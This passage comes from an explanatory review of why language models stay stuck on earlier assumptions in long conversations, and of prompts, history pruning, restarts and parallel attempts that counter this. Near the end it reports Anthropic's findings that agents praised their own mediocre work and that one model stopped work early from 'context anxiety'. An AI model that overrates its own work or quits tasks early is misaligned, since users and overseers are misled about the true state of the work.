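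A model can be good at correcting errors it would never have made but poor at finding its own, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models rarely corrected their answers. Most of Tsui's errors came from outside the model, and some were obvious. In Kang and colleagues' traces, the model had just made the errors itself while trying to solve the problem, so whatever misled it the first time could mislead it again.

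Developers can also limit revision to the cases where it is likely to help. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a second answer, based on signals in the first such as the model's confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, and the method did not always work. On a causal reasoning test, it left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at the original 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%.

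## Prompts that delay commitment or ask for alternatives

Users and developers can give a model instructions before it answers, as well as asking it to reconsider afterward. For example, they can tell it to ask about missing details before it starts, or to list several approaches before choosing one. These instructions leave the conversation history in place and need no retraining, so anyone who uses a chatbot can try them.

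### Asking before answering

Lin and colleagues compared four ways of responding to an ambiguous request. In the first three, the model answered directly, listed its assumptions before answering, or asked a question first. In the fourth, which they call the two-phase policy, it resolved what was unclear and then wrote a new answer from the clarified request.

| Policy | Contamination | Committed to a wrong reading |
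|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1.20 | 40.0% |
| List assumptions, then answer | 0.82 | 27.3% |
| Ask a question first | 0.40 | 0.0% |
| Two-phase policy | 0.00 | 0.0% |

The contamination scores, which measure traces of the wrong reading, are much higher than in the main experiments. This is probably because the scale is different, so these scores can be compared only with each other.

Listing assumptions may have helped less because the model still acted on them. Asking first prevented every wrong commitment, but partly by definition, since a reply that only asks a question does not commit to any reading. The paper's intervention tests had only 200 trials in total, at most 50 per policy, and with groups that small the difference between 40.0% and 27.3% could be due to chance.

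In another test, the model asked a question 15.0% of the time without special instructions and committed to a wrong reading 42.5% of the time. When told to ask if it was uncertain, it always asked and never committed to a wrong reading. But every request in the test was ambiguous, so a model that asked about everything would have got a perfect score. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone tends to make models either ask about every query or ask vague questions that don't bring out the missing information.

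Lin and colleagues suggest a rule for when to ask. The model should identify the set S of missing details that would change its answer substantially:

S = {s : Impact(s, y) > τ}

Here s is a missing detail, Impact(s, y) is how much the answer y depends on it, and τ is a threshold. If S contains any details, the model asks about the most important one. Otherwise, it answers. The researchers did not test this rule or explain how to measure impact, but it shows why some questions are better than others.

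Suppose the login assistant asks whether the failures affect only customers who recently changed their details. To use invented numbers, the answer will be yes 90% of the time if the stale cache is to blame, and 10% of the time if either of the other causes is. A yes would then raise the probability that the stale cache is to blame from 30% to 79%, and a no would lower it to 5%. An open-ended question such as "Can you tell me more about the problem?" might not change the probabilities at all.

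Asking a good question does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of conversations about financial data, Llama and Qwen models quickly learned from fine-tuning when to ask, but their main remaining weakness was answering correctly after the user replied. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), coding models questioned a simulated user until all their sampled programs behaved the same way. After one question, the programs all behaved the same way but were wrong for 37.3% to 76.5% of tasks in several versions of one benchmark, a higher share than before the question.

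Questions also take up the user's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about relevant details that users can supply. It matched GPT-5's success rate on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

Extra discussion can also lower accuracy. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks given in pieces. Adding two user messages that clarified a requirement without changing it lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 51.0%. A good question may still be worth asking, because its answer adds new information and those messages did not.

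### Asking for several ideas at once

A model can also propose alternatives itself before it starts work, and the request for them can be simple. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares a plain request for all possible answers with verbalized sampling, which has the model state a probability for each answer. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o's first 50 answers covered 89.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 84.3% with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the two methods were about equal.

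*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. The models proposed solutions to 81 design problems, each in a plain version and six versions with an added adjective. Two control prompts only asked for many creative solutions. Others followed established creativity methods such as brainstorming and TRIZ, a method for solving engineering problems, and four were designed for language models.

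The researchers converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance D between ideas. The novelty of an idea I is its distance from the nearest idea J that the control prompts produced:

novelty(I) = min D(I, J)

Rarity uses the same formula but compares the idea with everything the model proposed for that problem under all 25 prompts. Diversity is the average distance between each idea and its nearest neighbour in the same list.

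| Prompt | Ideas per list | Novelty | Rarity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First control prompt | 24.2 | 0.468 | 0.237 | 0.433 |
| Best prompt designed for language models | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.294 | 0.460 |
| Best brainstorming prompt | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.268 | 0.438 |
| Best TRIZ prompt | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.289 | 0.465 |

The best prompt designed for language models raised novelty by 12%, rarity by 24% and diversity by 6% over the first control prompt. These two prompts are the fairest to compare because they produced lists of about the same length. Ideas in a longer list tend to have closer neighbours, which favours the short TRIZ lists. The novelty measure also puts the control prompts at a disadvantage, since it compares their ideas with other ideas from the same prompts.

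Short prompts did as well as elaborate ones. One of the more successful prompts added little more than "Let's think outside the box, meaning let's go outside conventional categories of ideas." Carichon and his co-authors suggest that the explicit request for unconventional ideas matters more than the creativity method. Different models still proposed similar solutions, most of them digital.

The measures do not show whether an idea would work, which matters more in a diagnosis than originality. The prompts also included no earlier attempts in the context. The experiment therefore shows that wording can modestly widen a model's first list of ideas, but not that it can make a model abandon an approach it has followed for 50 turns.

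### Repeating the requirements

When a user supplies requirements over several turns, the software can repeat the earlier ones. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on their four pass-or-fail tasks. In one condition, each new message began with "Just to reiterate:" and a list of everything the user had said so far. In the other, the user revealed all the requirements as usual, and then one extra message repeated them.

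| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Repetition at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One restatement at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |

For GPT-4o, repetition at every turn recovered 18% of the loss and the final restatement recovered 52%. But software cannot use the final restatement in this form, because a user may read the answer and then add another requirement, so the last message can't be identified in advance. The researchers knew when to restate everything only because they controlled the simulated user.

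Part of the final restatement's advantage may come from the extra attempt it gave the model, since the last message contained every requirement in both conditions. A control with an extra turn but no restatement would show how much the extra attempt contributed. People can write such a restatement themselves when they think they have finished explaining a task.

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the last message of a conversation restated every requirement than when it received them all in a single message. The text of the two messages was nearly the same, so the main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. Forgetting cannot easily explain the gap, because the model had just received every requirement again.

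Newer models still have trouble when requirements arrive over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found that GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5% when the user revealed details gradually, revised some of them and switched between related tasks.

### Summaries, ledgers and lists of readings

Lin and colleagues tested whether a different record of the conversation would help. They compared the plain history with a summary, step-by-step reasoning, and a ledger in which the model kept a single current description of the task.

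| Strategy | Success | Contamination | Revised the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | 43.2% | 0.177 | 90.7% |
| Summary | 48.7% | 0.228 | 89.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 | 87.9% |
| Single ledger | 44.6% | 0.295 | 85.8% |

The summary produced the most successes but also more contamination than the plain history. A summary can make the requirements easier to find while recording a guess as a fact. In the memo example, "the user needs a memo for a review" might become "the user needs a memo for a board meeting". In a separate analysis, 62.5% of summaries turned an open question into a settled one. Only 5.0% contained the wrong reading, so most of these premature conclusions did no obvious harm. The ledger has a similar weakness, because a single description leaves no room for a second possibility.

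Keeping several readings in view did not reliably help either. Going from one reading to five raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 4.7% to 19.1% but lowered Flash's from 22.6% to 5.0%. Contamination averaged 1.029 with several readings, compared with 0.177 for the plain history in the same analysis. The contamination measure may be unfair to this method, since a reply that lists rejected readings necessarily contains traces of them, but that would not as easily explain the low success rates.

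An idea can cause errors even after the user has clearly rejected it. In a further condition, Chen and colleagues had the simulated user propose a change and then reject it. Average accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 55.4% without the proposal. Accuracy still fell from 91.7% to 84.2% when the whole task and the rejected proposal were in one message, so the effect does not require earlier replies from the model. These proposals came from the user, but a model's own list of alternatives also leaves rejected ideas in the context.

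### Telling the model to discard an assumption

After the user corrects a wrong assumption, a prompt can include an instruction to discard it and rebuild the answer. In Lin and colleagues' test, success rose from 17.5% to 27.5% with this instruction, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The percentages would fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers describe the test as a small check on their explanation, not as evidence that a prompt solves the problem.

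A larger experiment on recall was less encouraging. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a long stream of changing values for 46 categories, such as "visual art", and had to report the latest value of each. At 100 updates per category, an instruction to forget all earlier values of a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate. Wrong answers clustered around where the instruction appeared.

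Inserting an invented exchange worked better than telling the model to forget. The researchers added a question about the current values, a made-up reply, and a new user message that introduced the remaining updates as a fresh task. With this exchange in place, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. Recalling one value among many similar ones differs from revising a diagnosis, but the result suggests that an instruction to forget may be weak when the context contains a lot of old material.

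### Wording for the login assistant

No experiment has tested these methods together on a long debugging session, so the following prompts are adaptations. The first would come before the assistant opens any files:

> List five possible causes of the intermittent login failures, including at least two outside the code that issues credentials. For each, name an observation that would count against it. Then ask me the one question that would best distinguish between them, and wait for my answer before changing anything.

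This asks for the alternatives in one reply and keeps the diagnosis separate from the repair. It also asks for a specific question, to avoid a vague one. Once the main facts are known, the user can restate them without the assistant's guesses:

> Here is everything we have established. The failures are intermittent. They affect only customers who recently changed their details. All the rejected credentials were still valid. Work out the most likely cause from these facts.

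If the assistant continues to edit the credential code, the user can name the assumption and the work that depends on it:

> The credentials had not expired, so discard that explanation. Undo your changes to the renewal function unless another established fact supports them, and plan the next test from the facts above.

The last prompt mentions the renewal function because the assistant's edits are in the company's files as well as in the conversation. If the assistant only changed its explanation, the unnecessary code would remain, and the assistant would read it again the next time it opened the file.

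## Removing or rewriting parts of the history

When a prompt tells a model to discard an old theory, the theory stays in the context. The harness can remove it, or the user can start a new session. But removing history this way can also remove test results, corrections and other facts that took work to find, because they are mixed in with the guesses.

### What each operation loses

| Operation | What the model sees next | What it loses |
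|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The instructions and the last few turns | Anything found earlier, such as a test result from turn 5 |
| Periodic clearing | A history that grows to a limit and then shrinks to the latest turn or turns | All older results at each clearing |
| Compaction | A summary, usually with the latest turns | Details the summary leaves out, and often the doubt attached to a guess |
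| Omitting the model's replies | The user's messages | Correct calculations, and drafts the user may refer back to |
| Rewinding | Everything up to a chosen turn | Everything learned after that turn |
| Fresh start with a note | The task and the note | Whatever the note leaves out |
| Review in a separate session | The finished work | The reasons behind the work |

Windows and periodic clearing remove text by age, so they delete a test result as readily as a guess. A summary selects by content, but a model has to write it, and most of the summaries Lin and colleagues analyzed presented an open question as settled. Rewinding requires someone to know where the session went wrong, and it deletes everything after that point. If the login assistant first blamed expired tokens at turn 2 and looked up the rejected credentials at turn 20, rewinding to turn 1 removes both the guess and the evidence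 against it.

These operations don't undo the assistant's file edits, so in a new session the model may take the tidied renewal function as a sign that renewal was the problem.

Several of these operations are already routine in coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, as Huang and colleagues note.

### Clearing against a sliding window

Wan and colleagues compared four ways of handling the history in their eight environments, such as the mazes and the simulated shop. One was periodic clearing, which works as follows:

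1. After each round, the software adds the environment's message and the agent's reply to the history.
2. While the history has fewer than 12 rounds, the software keeps all of them.
3. When the twelfth round arrives, the software deletes everything except that round.
4. The history grows again until it next reaches 12.

The agent therefore works with between one and 11 past rounds, or six on average. The researchers compared this with a sliding window of six rounds, so the two methods supplied the same amount of history on average. In a third condition, the software cleared on the same schedule but added a summary each time. The average scores, out of 100, were:

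| Model | Full history | Window | Clearing with summaries | Clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

The summaries did not raise any model's average, so most of the gain over the full history seems to have come from deletion.

Clearing has an advantage over a window because a repeated pattern always stays visible in a window, while clearing leaves only one round, which is too short to show the pattern. In the maze test with planted back-and-forth moves, the agent reached the goal in 21 of 64 attempts with clearing, but in only two with a window.

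For the same reason, Qwen3-8B scored higher when the software kept fewer rounds at each clearing. It averaged 68.9 with one round kept, 67.1 with three, 62.1 with six and 60.7 with 11. Even when it could only ever see the latest round, it averaged 62.2, which is 7.8 points higher than with the full history.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of the agent's replies from that of length, because each deletion also removed the environment's messages. The maze test does, because both agents started with equally short histories. Wan and his co-authors also chose the best settings for each method using the same environments whose results they reported, which could inflate the results of every method except the full history. The "full" history was also limited. In the number puzzle 2048, for example, it covered at most 20 of up to 60 rounds. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and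 Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning.

GPT-4o-mini did best with the full history in two environments. It scored 62.0 on the household tasks, compared with 52.5 to 56.2 with the other methods, and 45.5 in the shop, compared with 37.8 to 42.2. The full history was also best for Qwen3-8B in one game and Llama-3.1-8B in another after extra training, but only by about one point or less.

A short history can hurt an agent on household tasks, where finding an object requires remembering which cupboards it has already searched. Wan and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 50 of these tasks, 16 times with clearing and 16 times with the window. Clearing, which sometimes lets the agent see 11 rounds back, did better on nine of the ten tasks where the success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. More history did not always help, though. In one task where the window did better, the agent with clearing met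 an unexpected result, decided the task was impossible, and kept issuing an exit command until the next clearing removed its earlier replies.

Clearing also takes less compute than a sliding window, which changes the beginning of the history at every turn and so prevents the software from reusing stored computation. With clearing, the model processed its input two to seven times as fast.

### Summaries that sound too certain

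On harder research questions, the agent needed more of the recent history. Wan and his co-authors tested a research agent on 128 questions from BrowseComp, which require long searches of the web. The agent scored 29.3% when each clearing left six rounds and 25.0% when it left none. It scored 27.7% when each clearing left no rounds but added a summary. With 256 runs per method, these differences could partly be due to chance.

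The summaries had a clearer effect on when the agent stopped. With only a summary, it answered before reaching the step limit in 63.7% of cases, compared with 29.3% when it had neither a summary nor past rounds. Its early answers were right 37.4% of the time with only a summary and 56.0% with neither. Some of that fall is expected, because an agent that answers more questions early will include more of the hard ones. But the summaries also often overstated the evidence. In ten of the 15 failed runs the researchers examined, they found definite language about uncertain matters. One summary stated that a television series "matches the criteria" and then that no evidence had been found for one of the criteria.

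Seven of the 15 summaries also left out searches that had failed, which could lead the agent to repeat them. When the agent could still see six rounds of the original history, a summary no longer made it answer early. Keeping a few original tool results may therefore provide a useful check on a summary's accuracy.

### A task that rewards forgetting

Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window on their running-total task with Gemma3 12B, a 2025 model. The model kept adding correctly for longer when the window contained fewer past turns.

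The task suits this method unusually well because the model needs only its last total, the new word and the dictionary. Sinha and colleagues point out that a fixed window works only when a task does not depend on turns from much earlier.

Even here, a model that forgets the earlier words can no longer go back to them to correct a wrong total. A diagnosis depends far more on old turns. For example, the lookup of rejected credentials at turn 5 may still be evidence against a theory at turn 50.

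### Leaving out the model's own replies

Huang and colleagues tested shorter histories on 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, covering subjects such as coding, mathematics, business and creative writing. They ran three open models and GPT-5.2 with the full history and with four reduced versions:

- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
- only the most recent exchange
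- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply
- only the current message

GPT-5 compared each response with the one based on the full history. Summaries and the most recent exchange each used about one eighth of the context and largely preserved quality for three of the four models. Keeping only the user's messages largely preserved quality for one model, and deleting the whole history did so for none.

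The test for "largely preserved" was lenient. The researchers accepted a reduced history if its confidence interval overlapped the full history's or fell short of it by no more than 10 percentage points, so some accepted cases may still involve a real loss. The replies in these histories came from the original conversations, which were mostly with other models. When the researchers instead let each model build up a history of its own replies, keeping only the user's messages often worked about as well as keeping the full history.

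Many messages did not depend on the earlier replies. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as self-contained requests. Others gave enough detail for a model to write a new answer without the earlier replies. For example, one user asked for a storage design and then replied with a list of requirements. A model could start the design again from that list and the original question.

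In other conversations, the model needed the missing reply. A user asked for references to support a text, then wrote "The second one is not working" and later "This reference is also not good." Without the list of references, a model can't identify which one the user means, and a one-sentence summary of the reply would probably not help. But only the reply with the list has to stay in the history.

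The researchers use the term context pollution for errors, invented facts and habits of style that spread from earlier replies to later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled responses by GPT-5.2 and found pollution in 104 of 729 turns (14%), across 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common type, with 39 cases, the response followed the assumptions or structure of an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. Another 30 responses carried over unsuitable code, and 27 repeated a false fact.

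Huang and colleagues tested whether length caused these three types of pollution. They took the affected turns, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 respond again. The pollution disappeared every time. This rules out length alone as the cause, but the result was partly guaranteed, because a model can't repeat a false fact from a reply that has been removed. Some cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, and the researchers do not report that control.

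A harness could decide at each turn whether to include the old replies. The researchers trained a classifier to predict when the full history would give a better response. Using the classifier to make this choice retained over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens. That saves far fewer tokens than reducing the context to one eighth, which suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which replies a later message will need.

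### Restarting after failed repairs

A programmer who asks a model to fix its code again and again has to decide when to give up on that version. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, calculate this point from how quickly a model's repairs stop working. They assume that the effectiveness of repairs falls exponentially:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E₀ is the initial effectiveness, t is the number of repair attempts, and λ measures how fast effectiveness falls. The number of attempts before it has fallen by θ percent is

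t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

rounded up to a whole number. For Llama-3.1-8B, λ was 1.11, so effectiveness falls by 80% after 1.4 attempts and the restart comes after two. For Codestral 22B, a coding model with a λ of 0.34, it comes after five. At the restart, the software deletes the conversation and gives the model only the original problem.

Adnan and Kuhn tested restarts with nine models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each model had six attempts per problem, including the first, with or without a restart. Restarting after an 80% fall helped all nine models, by 0.4 to 9.1 percentage points, with an average gain of 3.5. Restarting after a 50% fall helped seven models, while the other two each solved one fewer problem, and the average gain was 4.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B improved most, from 72.6% to 82.3% when restarted after the 50% fall. Restarts did not require more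 tokens in the researchers' examples, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 used about 18% fewer.

The falling repair rate is weak evidence of path dependence, because the easiest faults are repaired first. Suppose half of the faulty programs have a 50% chance of repair at each attempt and the other half have none. The first attempt repairs 25% of the faulty programs, the second 17% of those that remain and the third 10%, even though the history has no effect. The comparison with restarts avoids this bias, since both conditions use the same problems and the same number of attempts.

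Adnan and Kuhn's test does not show that the formula finds the best moment to restart, because they did not compare its restart points with a simple rule such as always restarting after the third attempt. They also estimated λ on the same problems they used to test the restarts. HumanEval is now too easy to separate strong models, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved every problem with so few repairs that they could not fit a curve.

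Restarting also requires unusually little repeated work in this setting, because the problem statement contains all the requirements and tests show whether a solution works. The login assistant, however, would have to repeat its investigation unless someone passed on the results.

### Reviewing the work in a new session

A user can keep the work and open a new session to review it, instead of starting again. The model then reviews the work without seeing the conversation that produced it, which might avoid the self-correction blind spot. But any second review might find more errors, so a fair test has to compare the new session's review with a second review in the original session.

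*Cross-Context Review* includes this control. Its author, Song Tae-Eun, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts in Korean, then added five errors to each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs per condition. The F1 score combines the share of errors the model found with the share of its findings that were correct:

| Review | Errors found | Correct findings | F1 |
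|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The review in a new session did better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper reported a significant difference from the single review, but the updated version excludes one single-review run because Song could not confirm that the recorded findings were the model's unedited output. With that run included, the difference would be significant.

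The results therefore support a narrow recommendation to use a new session for a second review, though even this is somewhat uncertain. The original sessions produced reviews in Korean and the new ones in English, and the scoring software compared both with error descriptions in Korean, which may have affected the scores. The second review in the original session may also have scored badly because the model avoided repeating problems it had already listed. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment does not show how well a new session would catch Claude's own mistakes.

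### Locating the turn that went wrong

If the harness could tell which turn introduced a wrong assumption, it could remove that assumption and keep the rest. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, do this for tasks in which an assistant narrows down a known list of options. The software records each thing the assistant thinks it has learned as a separate constraint. When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, at least one constraint may be wrong. For every option that could still be the right one, the software works out which constraints would have to be wrong, and gives constraint i the score

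cᵢ = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants option x, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if the option satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the total probability of the options that the constraint excludes.

In an invented example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." It has also correctly recorded "non-stop" and "under $300". The user rejects the only flight that meets all three, and four others remain:

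| Flights | Constraints they violate | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two evening flights | Time | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 |
| One flight with a stop | Non-stop | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| One expensive flight with a stop | Non-stop and price | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |

These weights assume that each record has a 90% chance of being right. Dividing by their total of 0.252 gives scores of 64% for the time, 36% for "non-stop" and 4% for the price. The scores can add up to more than 100% because several constraints may be wrong at once. If the highest score is very high, the software deletes that constraint. If it is moderate, the assistant asks the user to confirm the constraint. If it is low, the software leaves everything in place.

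Morosini and colleagues tested the method in guessing games in which Llama-3.1-8B asked the questions and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed an average of 8.1 further exchanges with the method, 20.2 when it checked its records with the user starting from the most recent, and 41.8 when it started again. In a separate game with 200 species of birds and artificial errors, the method took 20.5 exchanges and starting again took 428.

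A fresh start was much more competitive when the assistant could easily recover the information. In dialogues about bookings, where one question was enough to recover a requirement, starting again took 3.2 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for the targeted repair. Deleting the most suspicious constraints without checking them worked even better. The fresh starts in these experiments kept only the fact that the last guess was wrong, and a note with the confirmed answers would have reduced the number of exchanges they needed.

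Llama-3.1-8B was poor at finding its own errors. When it ranked its earlier updates by how likely they were to need repair, recovery took far longer, and the researchers' method reduced the number of exchanges by 41%. This is a reason to have something other than the assistant do the repair, although a stronger model might be better at finding its own errors.

The method needs a complete list of possible answers, and it assumes that the user's goal does not change. A login failure has no complete list of possible causes, so the method cannot score a cause that nobody has thought of, such as a stale cache.

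### Undoing what depended on an assumption

A wrong assumption also affects the work built on it, so deleting one turn may not be enough. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) deals with this by recording what a research agent's conclusions depend on. The software keeps a graph that links sources and evidence to claims, assumptions, plans and passages of the draft. If strong new evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the software withdraws that conclusion and any justification that supported nothing else. It marks as out of date the plans and passages that relied on the conclusion, and keeps findings that have independent support.

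In the login case, the additions to the log messages and the tidied renewal function would depend on the expired-token theory. If that theory failed, the software would mark both for review. It would keep the finding that only customers with recently changed details are affected, because that finding doesn't depend on the theory.

The system also tries to stop the agent from accepting a conclusion too soon. Before the agent commits, GPT-4o estimates the consequences, and the software calculates

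risk = ⅓(κ + λ + γ) × (1 − TC)

κ measures how far the commitment would narrow the alternatives, λ the share of the evidence that contradicts it, and γ how much later work the agent would have to redo if it proved wrong. TC is the estimated chance that further research would expose a mistake. All four lie between 0 and 1, and the software blocks a commitment if the risk is above 0.35. With invented values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.6. If TC is 0.5, the risk is 0.30 and the agent may commit. If the planned research is unlikely to reveal a mistake and TC is only 0.2, the risk is 0.48 and the agent has to keep looking.

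Abaskohi and colleagues tested the system on two sets of 100 research tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, later evidence contradicted 31.7% of accepted conclusions without the system and 13.1% with it. The researchers also turned off each part in turn. Recall is the share of the expected findings that appeared in the report, here on the first set of tasks:

| Version | Conclusions later contradicted | Recall |
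|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Undoing only | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Blocking only | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Both | 13.1% | 19.6% |

The first measure understates the benefit of undoing because it counts a contradicted conclusion even if the agent has already withdrawn it. It may also favour blocking, since an agent that commits to a conclusion later has less time left to meet contrary evidence. Recall is a better comparison, and blocking still improved it more than undoing did. The full system also improved recall for newer models, for example from 36.5% to 40.3% for GPT-5.4, but took 14% more time.

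In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o start from the least plausible of five possible answers. The original agent's recall fell from 16.2% to 12.9%, and the proportion of contradicted conclusions rose to 46.4%. The full system's recall fell less, from 19.6% to 17.9%. The graph's accuracy depends on how well GPT-4o reads the research, and the researchers did not measure how often it missed a dependency.

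### Resets in Anthropic's harnesses

Anthropic gives Claude Code users much simpler advice. It suggests that after correcting Claude more than twice on the same issue, they clear the session and write a better first prompt that includes what they have learned. The threshold of two is a rule of thumb and doesn't come from a published experiment, but the reasoning matches the evidence on failed repairs. Improving the prompt matters as much as clearing the session, because Claude could make the same guess again if given the old prompt.

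For long programming projects, Anthropic has distinguished compaction from a full reset, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and a structured handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. The company found that compaction was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to treat its context limit as near, a behavior the company calls "context anxiety".

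Context anxiety can make a model stop early and leave the right approach unfinished. This differs from path dependence, which can keep a model on a wrong approach even when it has plenty of space left. Changing only what the model is told about its remaining space could help tell the two apart. If the model then works for longer, the supposed limit was the problem. If it keeps editing the credential code, the history is the more likely cause. A reset can help with both, so a successful reset does not show which problem the model had.

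Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early in this way, which made the resets unnecessary in the same harness. Each reset that a developer keeps still requires a handoff, which can lose information. Anthropic had introduced the resets to prevent early stopping, so Opus 4.5 could still have been path dependent even though it no longer needed them.

The company has also used separate agents to do the work and to evaluate it. It found that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. It also found that making a separate evaluator more sceptical was easier than making an agent critical of its own work. In the company's programming harness, the evaluator could also use the finished application as a user would, which gave it new evidence as well as a separate context.

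### A handoff note for the login case

A handoff note should let a new session use the old results without adopting the old theory. For the login assistant, it might read:

> We need to find out why some customers intermittently fail to log in. The failures affect only customers who recently changed their details. We looked up the rejected credentials, and all were valid for at least another hour. The failures continued when we switched off the cache on server B, but the affected customers log in through server A, where we have not changed the cache. The log messages added in the earlier session are still in place, but we have undone that session's edits to the renewal function. Before changing anything, please propose several causes that fit these observations and a test that would distinguish between them.

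The note leaves out the earlier session's conclusions about expired tokens and the cache. The lookup result is enough to show that expiry is an unlikely cause. The note also names both servers, which shows that the cache test was run on the wrong one, so a new session can avoid repeating that mistake.

Someone should check the observations in the note against the original tool results before deleting the old session. For example, if the lookup covered only one day's rejected credentials, the note should include that limit, because the new session will have no other record of it.

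## Independent attempts and training against repetition

A handoff note gives a new session a clean start, and a harness can start several sessions from the same note and run them in parallel. If no session can read the others, a wrong guess in one does not enter the context of the rest. When one session settles on expired tokens as the cause, each of the others still has a 50% chance of naming a different cause.

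The attempts still use the same prompt and model, so they share any mistake in the note and tend towards the answers the model usually gives. Developers can counter this by varying the prompts. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HeavySkill*, suggest giving each attempt a different strategy, such as algebra for one and geometry for another. According to *OPE* (2026), researchers have paid less attention to how attempts explore a problem than to how software combines them afterwards.

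### Voting and tree search

In majority voting, a model writes several complete solutions and the software returns the most common final answer. Researchers introduced this method for language models in 2022 under the name "self-consistency". It works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for programs or essays, because two good programs or essays rarely match.

Tree of Thoughts (2023) instead branches partway through a solution. Software outside the model prompts the model for several possible next steps, scores the partial solutions and continues from the best ones. The method can abandon a bad step early, but it takes many separate calls to the model and usually needs a reliable way to score unfinished work.

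### Separate paths that share an ending

ParaThinker, which Wen and colleagues published in September 2025, trains a model both to reason along separate paths and to merge them:

1. The software starts up to eight paths from the same question. Each path begins with its own numbered marker, which training has linked to varied lines of reasoning.
2. While the paths grow, an attention mask limits each token to the question and the earlier text of its own path.
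3. When one path finishes or reaches its token limit, the software stops them all.
4. The model then writes the final answer with access to the question and every path.

Stopping every path as soon as one finished gave better results than waiting for them all. With eight paths, the smaller of two models solved 48.1% of the 2024 AIME problems when the software stopped early, compared with 42.5% when it waited. The researchers think stopping early helps because paths of equal length keep any one of them from dominating the merge.

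They trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 6,200 problems with several solutions each. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was:

| Method | Token limit | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 16K | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| One chain | 128K | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Vote among eight attempts | 8 × 16K | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker, eight paths | 8 × 16K | 63.2% | 77.0% |

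At the same total limit of 128K tokens, ParaThinker beat the single chain by 13.4 and 8.1 points. Most of this gain came from having separate attempts, since an ordinary vote among them, which needs no training, beat the single chain by 10.6 and 7.5 points. The trained merging step added the remaining 2.8 and 0.6 points.

The methods had equal token limits but may not have used equal numbers of tokens. The 1.5B model's attempts at AIME problems average about 12,000 tokens, so the single chain probably left most of its 128K limit unused. The comparison shows that a higher limit does not help a model that has already stopped, but it does not establish that each token is more useful in a parallel path.

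More paths can also lower accuracy when tokens are scarce. With 8K tokens in total, the smaller model solved 23.5% of the AIME problems with one path and 7.9% with eight, which had only 1K tokens each.

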